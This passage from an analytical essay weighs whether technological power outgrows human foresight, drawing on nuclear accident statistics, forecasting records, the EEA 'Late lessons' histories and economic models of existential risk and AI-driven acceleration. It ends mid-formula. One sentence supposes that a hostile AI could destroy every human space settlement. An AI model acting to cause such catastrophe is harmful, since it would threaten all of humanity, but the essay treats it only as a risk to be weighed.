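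Deaths from storms, floods, droughts and earthquakes have fallen too. The international disaster database EM-DAT records about half a million deaths a year in the 1920s and about 45,000 a year in the 2010s, although the world's population had nearly quadrupled. The older counts are rough, and a few enormous disasters dominate them. A cyclone that struck what is now Bangladesh in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people. Most people in its path had heard that a storm was coming, but few had anywhere safe to go. Bangladesh later built shelters and trained volunteers to spread warnings, and a cyclone at least as strong killed about 3,400 people in 2007.

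Technology has clearly made people safer from nature, which the thesis does not deny.

Disasters that people cause are harder to summarize, because the worst one can account for most of the deaths. Benjamin Sovacool, who studies energy policy, listed 279 major energy accidents between 1907 and 2007, with about 182,000 deaths. Some 171,000 of those people died after a typhoon broke a series of dams in central China in August 1975. The other 278 accidents killed about 11,000, so the number of accidents in a decade is almost useless as a guide to the number of deaths. A hydrologist, Chen Xing, had objected that Banqiao, one of the dams that broke, needed more sluice gates. Officials overruled him, so much of the harm followed from an unheeded warning.

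### How often reactor cores melt

After the Fukushima disaster, Rose and Sweeting estimated in *How safe is nuclear power?* (2016) that there is one core-melt accident for every 3,704 reactor-years. (A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.) Their method, explained in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (2018), excluded military and experimental reactors and counted Fukushima's three melted cores as one accident because the same tsunami had caused all three. That left four accidents: Dumfries in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The world's power reactors had run for 14,766 reactor-years by the end of 2011, or 3,692 per accident. The published figure is slightly higher, apparently because they first rounded the annual risk to 0.00027.

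With only four accidents, the 95% confidence interval for the risk is wide, from one accident in 1,442 reactor-years to one in 13,548. Even the low end of that range is higher than the one in 20,000 that the US government's Reactor Safety Study predicted in 1975. But that study was about American reactors, which had only one of the four meltdowns and had run for about 3,700 reactor-years. At the predicted rate, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time was 17%.

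Rose and Sweeting did the calculation because of Fukushima and ended the count in the year it happened, which tends to make the risk look high. Since then the world's reactors have run for roughly another 6,000 reactor-years without a core melt. If the true rate were one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, there would be about a 20% chance of going that long without one, so the newer record does not refute the estimate. Including those years lowers it to about one in 5,200.

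The estimated risk also depends on which reactors are counted. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core melts, or one per 1,900 reactor-years. It argues that the present risk is significantly lower, because most of the melts happened early in the industry's history, many of them at experimental reactors.

To find out whether operators had learned from experience, Rose and Sweeting needed a larger sample, so they included minor accidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does not publish a full list of accidents, so they had to rely on lists from the *Guardian* newspaper and Sovacool. The 16 accidents they used from the *Guardian* showed no significant trend. In Sovacool's data, with 99 accidents, the rate fell from 10 per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to 4 in 2010, while the industry's total experience grew about 150-fold.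 On average, the accident rate fell by about 12% with each doubling of experience.

Both lists are incomplete. Sovacool's has 13 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years in the United States and fewer than 4 elsewhere. American reactors may be worse, or a larger share of their accidents may be reported. Reporting may also have improved over time, which would hide some of the industry's learning. *Learning Curve Estimation Techniques for Nuclear Industry*, which uses nine core-damage accidents, finds more learning. It estimates that the chance that a plant had a serious flaw fell from 10% to 1% while the industry was developing. Operators probably learned a good deal in the early years and more slowly afterwards.

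### Fewer accidents, with most of the damage in one

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) measured the size of nuclear accidents as well as their frequency. It covers 174 accidents at nuclear facilities between 1946 and 2014, each of which killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. It calculates the cost of each accident in 2013 dollars, including evacuation, cleanup and lost electricity, and adds $6 million for each death.

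The rate of nuclear accidents costing at least $20 million fell from the 1970s, dropped further after Chernobyl and then leveled off. By 2014 it was between 0.002 and 0.003 per reactor per year, or about one accident a year worldwide. The median cost also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But Fukushima alone accounted for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents.

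A distribution has a heavy tail when very large events are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Wheatley and colleagues found that the accidents after 1980 fit a heavy-tailed curve called a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of damage greater than x is proportional to x to the power of −α. They estimated α at about 0.55, so accidents become only about 3.5 times rarer each time the damage grows tenfold. Twice as many accidents would therefore make the typical worst one about 3.5 times as costly.

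With α below 1, the average damage is infinite unless accidents have a maximum size. There must be a maximum, but nobody knows what it is. If Fukushima was as bad as accidents get, the expected loss is about $1.5 billion a year. If the worst possible accident is ten times as costly, the expected loss is about $5.5 billion a year, most of it from accidents larger than any that have happened.

Physicists call an event a dragon king when it is too large to fit even a heavy-tailed curve that fits the smaller ones. The group thought that the four largest releases of radiation were dragon kings, perhaps because an accident runs out of control once it passes a certain size. The evidence is thin, since the test used only 15 releases. One of the four was Three Mile Island, which ranks that high because the scale counts all the radioactivity that escaped, even though most of it was inert gas that did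 little harm. The same paper's test for financial damage did not reach the usual level of statistical significance. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concludes more firmly that the largest accidents are dragon kings in damage too, though it notes that its tests are weaker in part of the data.

The claim that the tail became heavier after 1980 is also uncertain. There were 44 accidents above $20 million before 1980 and 59 afterwards. If the later curve had applied before 1980 too, there would still have been about a 45% chance that none of the first 44 cost as much as Chernobyl, so the absence of such an accident may have been luck. A follow-up with 216 events, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, put the rate at 1 to 1.4 costly accidents a year, but it could not add many disasters to the tail because few have occurred.

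Nuclear power does not support the count version of the thesis very well, at least per reactor. It supports the worst-case version much better.

### Weather forecasts and technology forecasts

Weather forecasting probably has the best record of measured improvement of any field of prediction. *The Quiet Revolution of Numerical Weather Prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) found that forecasts three to ten days ahead had gained about one day of skill per decade, so a six-day forecast was as good as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. The US National Hurricane Center's three-day forecasts of a storm's position missed by more than 300 nautical miles on average in the 1980s, roughly 250 in the 1990s, 150 in the 2000s and 100 in the 2010s.

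These gains came from satellites, faster computers and better physics. More recently, researchers have trained machine-learning models on decades of past weather, without giving them the equations of the atmosphere. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running one alongside its physical model in February 2025 and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures. The US weather service followed in December 2025 with a model that needs 0.3% as much computing as its conventional one. The new model was better at predicting the tracks of tropical storms but worse at predicting their strength. In 2026 both services were using the two kinds of model together.

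Jonas's premise that prediction requires similar experience applies literally to models of this kind. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained one on data that excluded all the strongest tropical cyclones, then gave it the conditions that led up to some of them. It consistently forecast weaker storms. But when they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the model could apply what it had learned from strong storms in the others.

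Forecasters also find out every day whether they were right, which people who predict the effects of technology do not. In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, looked for studies that had scored forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found very few, and most of the forecasts were too vague to judge or lacked probabilities.

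Technology forecasts that have been scored show mixed accuracy. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. When Richard Albright checked the list in 2002, he found that fewer than half had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) scored forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and rated their accuracy as quite high. Those forecasts were also more accurate about information technology than about weapons and vehicles.

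Such forecasts are mostly about whether something will work, which is easier to predict than how it will affect society. *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, compared early predictions about the telephone's social effects with what happened. Some were impressive, but many were hard to score because the telephone had opposing effects. It made skyscrapers practical, since messengers would otherwise have filled the elevators, but it also helped people and businesses move to the suburbs.

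Nobody has a decades-long record of scored forecasts about technology's side effects, so we can't say whether the share of effects that people fail to foresee is rising or falling. Weather forecasting shows that foresight can improve for decades, but also that it has limits. Small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow over time, and most meteorologists think this rules out detailed forecasts more than about two weeks ahead.

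### Dates of warning and dates of action

Another way to test foresight is to take known harms and look for the first warning. The European Environment Agency, an EU body, did this in two collections of case studies. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) covers 14 hazards, including radiation, asbestos and CFCs. Each case study had to cover when the first credible warning came, what the authorities did about it, and what their action or inaction cost. A second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added leaded petrol, mercury and other hazards.

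The concluding chapter of the first volume, *Twelve late lessons*, distinguishes institutional ignorance, where somebody in society has the relevant information but the decision makers do not, from societal ignorance, where nobody has it. This is close to the distinction between unheeded and unforeseen harm. Most of the cases involved institutional ignorance, and many also involved societal ignorance. CFCs were a case of societal ignorance, and so was DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 doctors linked DES to a rare cancer in the women's daughters.

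The DES case is less discouraging because doctors could have prevented cancers without foreseeing them. A 1953 clinical trial had found that the drug did not prevent miscarriages, so they already had reason to stop prescribing it.

| Hazard | Early warning | Early control | Ban, phase-out or treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos (United Kingdom) | 1898 | 1931 | 1998–99 |
| Leaded petrol (United States) | 1922 | 1976 | 1995 |
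| CFCs | 1974 | 1978 | 1987 |
| Global warming (warning inside Exxon) | 1977 | None comparable | 1992 treaty without binding limits |

Governments agreed on a treaty to limit CFCs 13 years after the first warning, but they took much longer to act on asbestos and lead. People had known about those two dangers the longest, so ignorance can hardly explain the delays.

#### Asbestos

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, named asbestos work as one of four dusty trades that were injuring workers' lungs. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, describes the warnings that followed. In 1906 a doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten men from the same workroom, but nobody checked the claim. By 1918 some American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. In 1930 a government study found that 66% of those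 who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs.

Britain introduced controls on asbestos dust in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities brought two prosecutions over the next 37 years. A 1955 study found that long-term workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that can follow only a few months of exposure. Britain banned all forms of asbestos almost forty years later.

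Neither Deane nor anyone else in 1898 foresaw mesothelioma, so some of the harm went unforeseen for decades. But effective dust control would have reduced it anyway, because the same dust causes all three diseases. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have prevented about 34,000 of the 52,600 cases of disease that the government expected in the Netherlands between 1969 and 2030.

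Slow diseases also make it easy to believe that a problem is over. Factories usually became less dusty over time, so when researchers showed that past conditions had been deadly, managers could reply that present conditions were much better. The managers might have been right, but nobody could check for another 20 to 40 years. Gee and Greenberg call this the latency lacuna.

#### Leaded petrol

Thomas Midgley, who later demonstrated the first CFC coolant, discovered that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect on busy streets and seriously threaten public health. When the head of the service asked about this, Midgley replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Needleman and Gee tell the story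 in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*.

By 1925 tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive, had killed about a dozen of the workers who made it and driven others mad. At a one-day government conference that May, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before anyone noticed. A committee then spent seven months examining 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer exposure might give a different result and urged the government to keep investigating. The government did not do so, and the industry paid for nearly all the research for the next forty years.

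The United States phased out leaded petrol between 1976 and 1995. The average level of lead in American children's blood fell from 13.7 micrograms per deciliter in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. By then researchers had found that amounts of lead too small to cause obvious symptoms lower children's intelligence. Henderson had predicted the spread and the slow poisoning but not this effect.

Midgley is therefore responsible for one clear case of each kind of harm. He dismissed expert warnings about lead, but there were none about CFCs.

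#### The oil industry's climate projections

In 2015 journalists published internal documents showing that Exxon's scientists had warned managers about global warming since 1977. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) tested how accurate the company's forecasts were. They found 16 temperature projections in 12 memos and scientific papers dated between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, often with outside researchers, and had taken the other four from elsewhere.

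The researchers compared each projection with the temperatures that followed and counted it as accurate if the difference was within statistical uncertainty. Depending on the method, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. The average projected warming was 0.20°C per decade, about the same as in independent forecasts from the period. The researchers also calculated a skill score, which compares a forecast's errors with those of simply assuming no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and the company's averaged between 67% and 75%.

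The skill score is the more informative measure, because a projection with wide error bars passes the first test more easily. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023) adds that the projections NASA's James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 had skill scores of only 38% to 66%. This comparison is a little unfair to Hansen, because his scenarios included fast growth in CFCs, which the Montreal Protocol then prevented. Two of the study's authors disclose that they had given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies.

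ExxonMobil publicly cast doubt on climate models for years after its own scientists had found them useful. Independent scientists had also published similar forecasts, which any government could read, yet carbon dioxide emissions were higher in 2024 than in any earlier year. Climate change is the largest case of unheeded harm so far, and more accurate temperature forecasts in 1980 would probably have made little difference.

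According to the preface to the first *Late lessons* volume, quoted in the European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making*, lack of political will seemed to matter even more in these histories than lack of trusted information.

### Counting false alarms

Anyone who acts on every warning will often act on false ones. When the agency prepared its first volume, it asked industry representatives for cases in which governments had taken precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but it found none it considered suitable. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, possible candidates for later study included the millennium bug.

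Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* in the second volume, collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms. They agreed about only four. One was the US government's 1976 vaccination campaign against swine flu, which caused some deaths, though the feared epidemic never came. The others were restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, on food irradiation, and on corn because of a plant disease.

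The other 84 cases included real dangers, such as acid rain, and risks for which the evidence was still uncertain. Each group made up about a third of the original list. In most of the remaining cases, no government had acted. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if there had been a regulation and they were highly confident that the danger did not exist. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism did not qualify, because no regulator had restricted the vaccine. Yet many parents refused it, and measles returned to places where it had almost disappeared.

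Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that in an earlier version of the count, the researchers had classed many uncertain risks as real without evidence of harm, for example by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. Such criteria would make false alarms look rare even if they were common.

A simpler problem with using the figure is that the 88 cases were a list of complaints about regulation, not a sample of warnings. To learn how often warnings are right, we would have to start with a set of warnings, such as every hazard named in the British factory inspectors' reports for 1898, and find out how many were real. The agency instead compared four cases with a collection of disasters that editors had chosen because people had missed the warnings. That comparison does not support its conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with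 missed warnings.

In 2007, 2009 and 2011, the agency warned that mobile phones might cause brain tumors, and the 2013 volume has a chapter on the subject. A large review for the World Health Organization in 2024 found that they probably do not. The 2013 volume also warned about the danger of insecticides to honeybees, and in 2018 the European Union banned outdoor use of three of these insecticides after its food safety authority confirmed the danger. Two cases are far too few to calculate how often the agency's warnings prove right, but they are fairer evidence than the historical chapters because nobody knew the outcomes when the agency chose them.

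### Hindsight

The agency asked contributors to the first volume to judge decisions by the spirit of the times, without hindsight, which is hard to do on request. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how it had ended, giving each a different ending. People tended to think the ending they had heard had been likely all along. When he asked others to answer as if they did not know the ending, they could not ignore it.

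Many of the authors also had a personal connection to their subjects. The European Environment Agency says it chose them because they had already worked extensively on the cases. David Gee had visited asbestos factories as a union safety adviser, and Herbert Needleman had done some of the main research on lead's effects on children. They knew the archives well, but they were unlikely to be the most sympathetic judges of officials who had done nothing.

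The dates are still correct, and Deane did warn about asbestos dust and the lungs in 1898. But the argument that officials should have picked out her warning from all the others at the time is weak, and hindsight makes it look stronger than it is. By 1930 the government had measured the disease in its own study, so the argument that officials should have acted is strong from then on. The case for calling asbestos an unheeded harm depends mostly on the decades after 1930.

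The selection of cases also affects the balance between unheeded and unforeseen harm. Hazards that people warned about are good subjects for a chapter because the warnings leave documents for historians to find. Unforeseen harms leave no such record, and those still undiscovered are missing from both volumes. The volumes are therefore good evidence that heeding warnings would have prevented a great deal of harm, but they probably overstate the unheeded share of all the harm technology has done.

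Some precautions make sense even when the harm is unknown. The European Environment Agency argues that the persistence of CFCs alone would have been a reason to use less of them, or to recover them from old refrigerators, long before 1974.

### Evidence that only survivors can collect

Workers in British asbestos factories in the 1980s sometimes pointed to the annual party for pensioners as proof that the work was safe. Gee and Greenberg call this the pensioners' party fallacy, because only surviving workers could attend. Deane had noticed in 1898 that every unhealthy trade has a few long-serving workers who seem to thrive on it.

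A civilization's own history cannot include an accident that ended it, because nobody would be left to record it. Astronomers also have not found any other civilizations whose accidents we could count.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) worked out the effect in *Anthropic Shadow*. If 1,000 civilizations each run a 10% risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone nine times out of ten, about 100 will suffer it and 90 of those will end. Of the 910 survivors, only 10 will have the catastrophe in their records. Historians who compared the survivors' records would estimate the risk at about 1% instead of 10%, and their error would be larger if the catastrophe were deadlier.

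Philosophers disagree about what a single civilization should conclude from its own survival. On one view, survival is no evidence about the risk, because people could not have observed anything else. Teruji Thomas rejects this view in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). A prisoner who survives a firing squad has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death.

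Thomas's view seems more plausible, but for moderate risks the choice between the two views makes little difference. Suppose that in 1945 someone thought it equally likely that new technology carried a 1% or a 0.01% annual risk of ending civilization. The chance of surviving the next eighty years would be about 45% at the higher risk and 99% at the lower. Having survived, that person should raise the probability of the lower risk from 50% to 69%. Eighty years without a catastrophe would still leave it far from settled which risk was correct, even though one is a hundred times the other. An annual risk of 10% is much easier to reject, because the chance of surviving eighty years would have been about 1 in 4,600.

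The record since 1945 also covers nuclear weapons for all eighty years but recent inventions for only a few. People can instead study smaller accidents and near misses, as Sagan did with nuclear forces, and estimate how often one might have become much worse. They have to extrapolate beyond the largest event on record to make such estimates, and for nuclear accidents even the expected annual cost depends on how far they extrapolate.

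## Total risk when technology speeds up and safety does not

People can accept most of what Jonas and Beck say about new dangers and still want technology to advance faster. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that faster progress usually lowers the chance that humanity ever destroys itself. Their argument is the most serious formal challenge to the idea that danger grows with technological power.

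They study existential catastrophes, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. The formula U = N × u × h adds up harms from many actions, which makes little sense for a harm that can happen only once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add up the hazard rate instead. This is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If X is the hazard summed over a period, then

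survival = e^(−X)

where e is about 2.718. A hazard of 1% a year lasting 50 years makes X equal to 0.5, so the chance of survival is about 61%. If the dangerous period lasts only 25 years, X is 0.25 and the chance rises to about 78%.

Over an unlimited future, humanity has a chance of surviving only if X is finite. A hazard that stays at 0.1% a year forever adds up to infinity, and a catastrophe becomes more likely than not within about 700 years. A hazard that starts at 0.1% and halves every century adds up to only 0.14, which leaves an 87% chance that no such catastrophe ever happens. (These figures leave out natural dangers such as asteroids, which are much smaller.)

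### The danger of staying and the danger of moving

State risk is the danger of being at a particular level of technology. For example, while countries keep nuclear weapons ready to launch, every year brings some chance of war, even if nobody invents anything. The total state risk from a stretch of technology is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up across the levels. Moving through the stretch twice as fast halves the total, as in the example of 50 and 25 years.

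Stopping technological progress for good is worse than speeding it up, though speeding up may look reckless at the time because dangerous technologies arrive sooner and the yearly hazard rises sooner. If progress stops, the hazard never falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine resetting the world to 1924 again and again. Life in 1924 may have been safer than it is now, but each time people would have to get through the nuclear standoffs of the following century, and eventually they would presumably fail.

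This argument works only if the hazard eventually falls close enough to zero. If it doesn't, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and faster progress may make it happen sooner. The argument also assumes that all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering viruses may well do more for safety than speeding up or slowing down all research.

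Transition risk is the danger of taking each new step. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists checked whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Any such danger would have come from the test itself, so waiting another year to run it would not have added to the danger. The economist Charles Jones compares this kind of risk to Russian roulette. Ten experiments that each have a 1% chance of ending the world leave about a 90% chance of survival, whether they take ten years or a hundred. Stopping after five raises that chance to about 95%.

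Doing several experiments at once could be more dangerous than doing them in sequence, for example because nobody can learn from one before starting the next. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the yearly transition hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years, so the total stays the same. If ζ is greater than 1, faster progress increases the total transition risk.

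Suppose a civilization has to cross a stretch of technology where the state hazard is 1% a year. If ζ is 2, total transition risk is inversely proportional to the number of years the crossing takes. Let it be 4 divided by that number:

| Years to cross | State risk | Transition risk | Total risk (X) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 56% |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 67% |
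| 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 61% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 43% |

The safest crossing takes 20 years, so a civilization on course to take 50 should speed up and one on course to take five should slow down.

In a new version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". The business newsletter 2PM took this as an argument against slowing down, and its article *Strategy* (2026) tells executives that risk "is outrun". But the article also quotes a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the safest growth rate can be finite. Growing faster than that rate would add to the risk, and nobody knows whether the world is above or below it.

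### Why richer societies might buy more safety

The case for speed needs some reason to expect the hazard to fall. In an earlier draft, Aschenbrenner (2019) suggested that people become willing to pay more for safety as they get richer. Giving up some consumption hurts a rich society less than a poor one, which has more urgent uses for its money, and the rich society also has a more comfortable future to protect. Risk would then rise and later fall as wealth grows. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed it for income inequality.

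In the 2024 model, technology determines how much a society could consume, and a planner decides what fraction x it does consume. The rest pays for safety, including the cost of banning profitable but dangerous products. The hazard is proportional to

A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology. In the main simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard, while halving the fraction consumed cuts the hazard by three quarters. The planner weighs consumption now against the chance of losing the future, and need not care much about distant generations.

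Whether humanity can survive indefinitely then depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds as much to welfare as the last, the planner never devotes enough resources to safety and catastrophe is certain. If each doubling adds less than the one before, the hazard eventually falls fast enough for X to be finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the economic evidence favors the second case.

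Their simulation starts in about 1949. The hazard is now about 0.1% a year, peaks at nearly 0.2% in about 25 years, and then declines. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. They chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see, so the simulation is not a forecast, but it shows how slowly the hazard might decline. In the long run it falls by only 0.4% a year, and more than 90% of the remaining risk comes after the peak.

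Three centuries after the peak, the simulated society is also giving up more than 95% of its potential consumption for safety, although it is so productive that people still live better than before. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the real sacrifice because it leaves out the cost of regulation, but even a thousand times as much would be only about 0.1% of output.

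Trammell and Aschenbrenner also calculate that a sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points, but would raise the chance of catastrophe over the next 15 years from about 1.7% to 2.1%. In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader of the 2019 draft similarly noted that faster growth seemed to increase the risk of extinction over the first hundred years. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

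For anyone who doubts human foresight, a bigger problem with the model is that its planner knows how dangerous each level of technology is and how much each sacrifice would improve safety, so there is no foresight gap. In 1950, by contrast, no amount of wealth would have persuaded anyone to give up CFCs to protect the ozone layer, because nobody knew that CFCs damaged it. Wealth can pay for research that might uncover such dangers and for general precautions such as lifeboats, but both are less reliable than paying to remove a known hazard.

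The planner also acts on what it knows, whereas Britain, then one of the richest countries in the world, took a century to ban asbestos after the first warning about it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of faster growth, and they cite researchers who think present policy is far from optimal.

### Will the dangerous period end?

The astronomer Carl Sagan used the phrase "time of perils" for the period in which a civilization can destroy itself but has not yet learned to control its technology. The philosopher David Thorstad defines the time-of-perils hypothesis as the view that existential risk will stay high for several centuries and then drop to a low level if humanity survives. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he calls the hypothesis "probably false".

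Thorstad mainly asked how valuable it is to reduce existential risk. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect only about four more centuries, so avoiding one catastrophe gains fairly little time before the next. The gain is enormous only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is tiny. Suppose the risk eventually falls to 1 in 10,000 per century. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth about 160 extra centuries like the present one, by Thorstad's formula. If it lasts twenty, the same cut is worth only about three, because humanity has about a 1% chance of surviving the whole period.

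Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporters of the hypothesis had mostly asserted it, and they offer the effect of wealth as a reason to believe it. Thorstad had criticized the model in Aschenbrenner's earlier draft, and a participant in a forum discussion, also titled *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, thought that model depended on safety research reducing risk exponentially and fast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model withstands the criticism. But it still requires β to be greater than α, which means that a society can always lower the hazard by spending all its gains from new technology on safety. They reply that if this assumption is false, civilization is doomed whether it grows quickly or slowly, which may be true but is not evidence for the assumption.

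In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Matthew Rendall suggests other ways the danger might end. He argues that a benign superintelligent AI might permanently suppress the other existential risks, and that this does not seem wildly unlikely even if the odds are against it. He also points out that superintelligence may arrive only once, so humanity would not face the same danger again every century, which would make it a transition risk in the terms used here.

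In *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), Rendall disputes Thorstad's view that spreading through space would not lower the risk enough. If ten settlements each had an independent 10% chance of dying out in a century, the chance of losing all ten that century would be 1 in 10 billion. But a hostile AI or a war might destroy them all. If the chance of that were 1 in 1,000 per century, it would account for almost all the risk. Extra emergency pumps at a nuclear plant have limited benefit for the same reason, since a single cause can disable all of them. Even so, a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century is far lower than 20%.

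The hypothesis seems more plausible than Thorstad allows, because humanity only recently became able to destroy itself and has barely begun to pay for safety. But nobody has shown that the hazard will fall at all, let alone fast enough.

### When safety improves on a fixed schedule

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample to their own argument, in which safety improves with time but does not speed up when technology does. The hazard at time t is

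(1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^−2

The left-hand factor is the danger from technology, which grows faster when k is larger. The right-hand factor represents policies and tools that make people safer every year, whatever happens to technology.

| k | Total risk by t = 99 | Survival to t = 99 | Total risk, no time limit | Survival, no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 17% | 2 | 13.5% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 1% | unlimited | none |
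| 1.5 | 18 | about 1 in 66 million | unlimited | none |

If the starting hazard were a tenth as large, total risk for k = 0.5 would fall to 0.2 and the chance of survival would rise to about 82%. The civilization with k = 1.5 would still not survive, because a tenth of an unlimited total is still unlimited.

The hazard falls over time in all three rows. With k = 1.5, it drops to a tenth of its original level by t = 99 and keeps falling, but so slowly that catastrophe is still certain eventually. In general, if danger grows as (1 + t)^k and safety divides it by (1 + t)^s, humanity has a chance of surviving only if s is greater than k + 1.

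If technology represents power and the safety factor represents foresight, this is the exact condition under which power outgrowing foresight is fatal in this model. Survival requires foresight to grow faster than the thesis suggests. If foresight only keeps pace with power, the hazard stays constant, which is fatal in the long run, and growing slightly faster than power is not enough either.

Equating safety with foresight is an interpretation that Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not make. Lifeboats save people even in accidents nobody predicted, and a correct forecast does not help if officials ignore it. Foresight is one source of safety, and the condition applies to all sources combined.

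Safety probably improves on a partly fixed schedule. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear no matter how quickly industry introduces new materials, but weather forecasts improved partly because computers did. Suppose each 1% advance in technology reduces the hazard by half a percent, in addition to the scheduled improvement. Raising k from 0.5 to 1.5 then lowers the chance of survival from about 26% to 2%. This is better than falling to zero, but faster progress is still very harmful. It becomes harmless in this model only if safety improves at least in proportion to technology.

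### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They also discuss what might not speed up with it. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into a decade. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

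If technology advanced ten times faster and people also thought and acted ten times faster, the same events would happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse think asymmetric acceleration is more likely, where technology speeds up but people still need time to think and talk, and many institutions keep to fixed timetables. It would be as if technology advanced at its current pace but everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who advised his brother the president during the Cuban Missile Crisis, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their decision would probably have been quite different and far riskier.

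A shorter crisis could still be safer if the main danger were an accident while forces are on alert, since there would be less time for one to happen. The danger from bad decisions depends more on how many decisions people must make and how well they make them. Suppose a century contains ten crises, each with a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance of getting through all ten is about 82%. If the same ten crises happen within a decade, and haste raises the risk of each to 5%, that chance drops to about 60%.

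MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect research to speed up most in mathematics and computer simulation, and less in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Research into side effects is often slow, as it was with asbestos. AI advisers might help people make better decisions, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human brains and institutions to set a limit. They argue that people should prepare for rapid progress, for instance by designing institutions before they need them, but they do not claim that it would be worse overall than progress at the present rate.

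### When a delay is worth its cost

The economist Li Gan compares the costs and benefits of delay directly in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In his model, safety research reduces the hazard from every later AI system, and delay gives researchers more time to do it. But the existing systems also remain dangerous while everyone waits. For a short pause, after which development resumes along the same path, the reduction in total risk per month is

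m × R − w

where m is the fraction of later hazard that a month of safety research removes, R is the total risk still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still.

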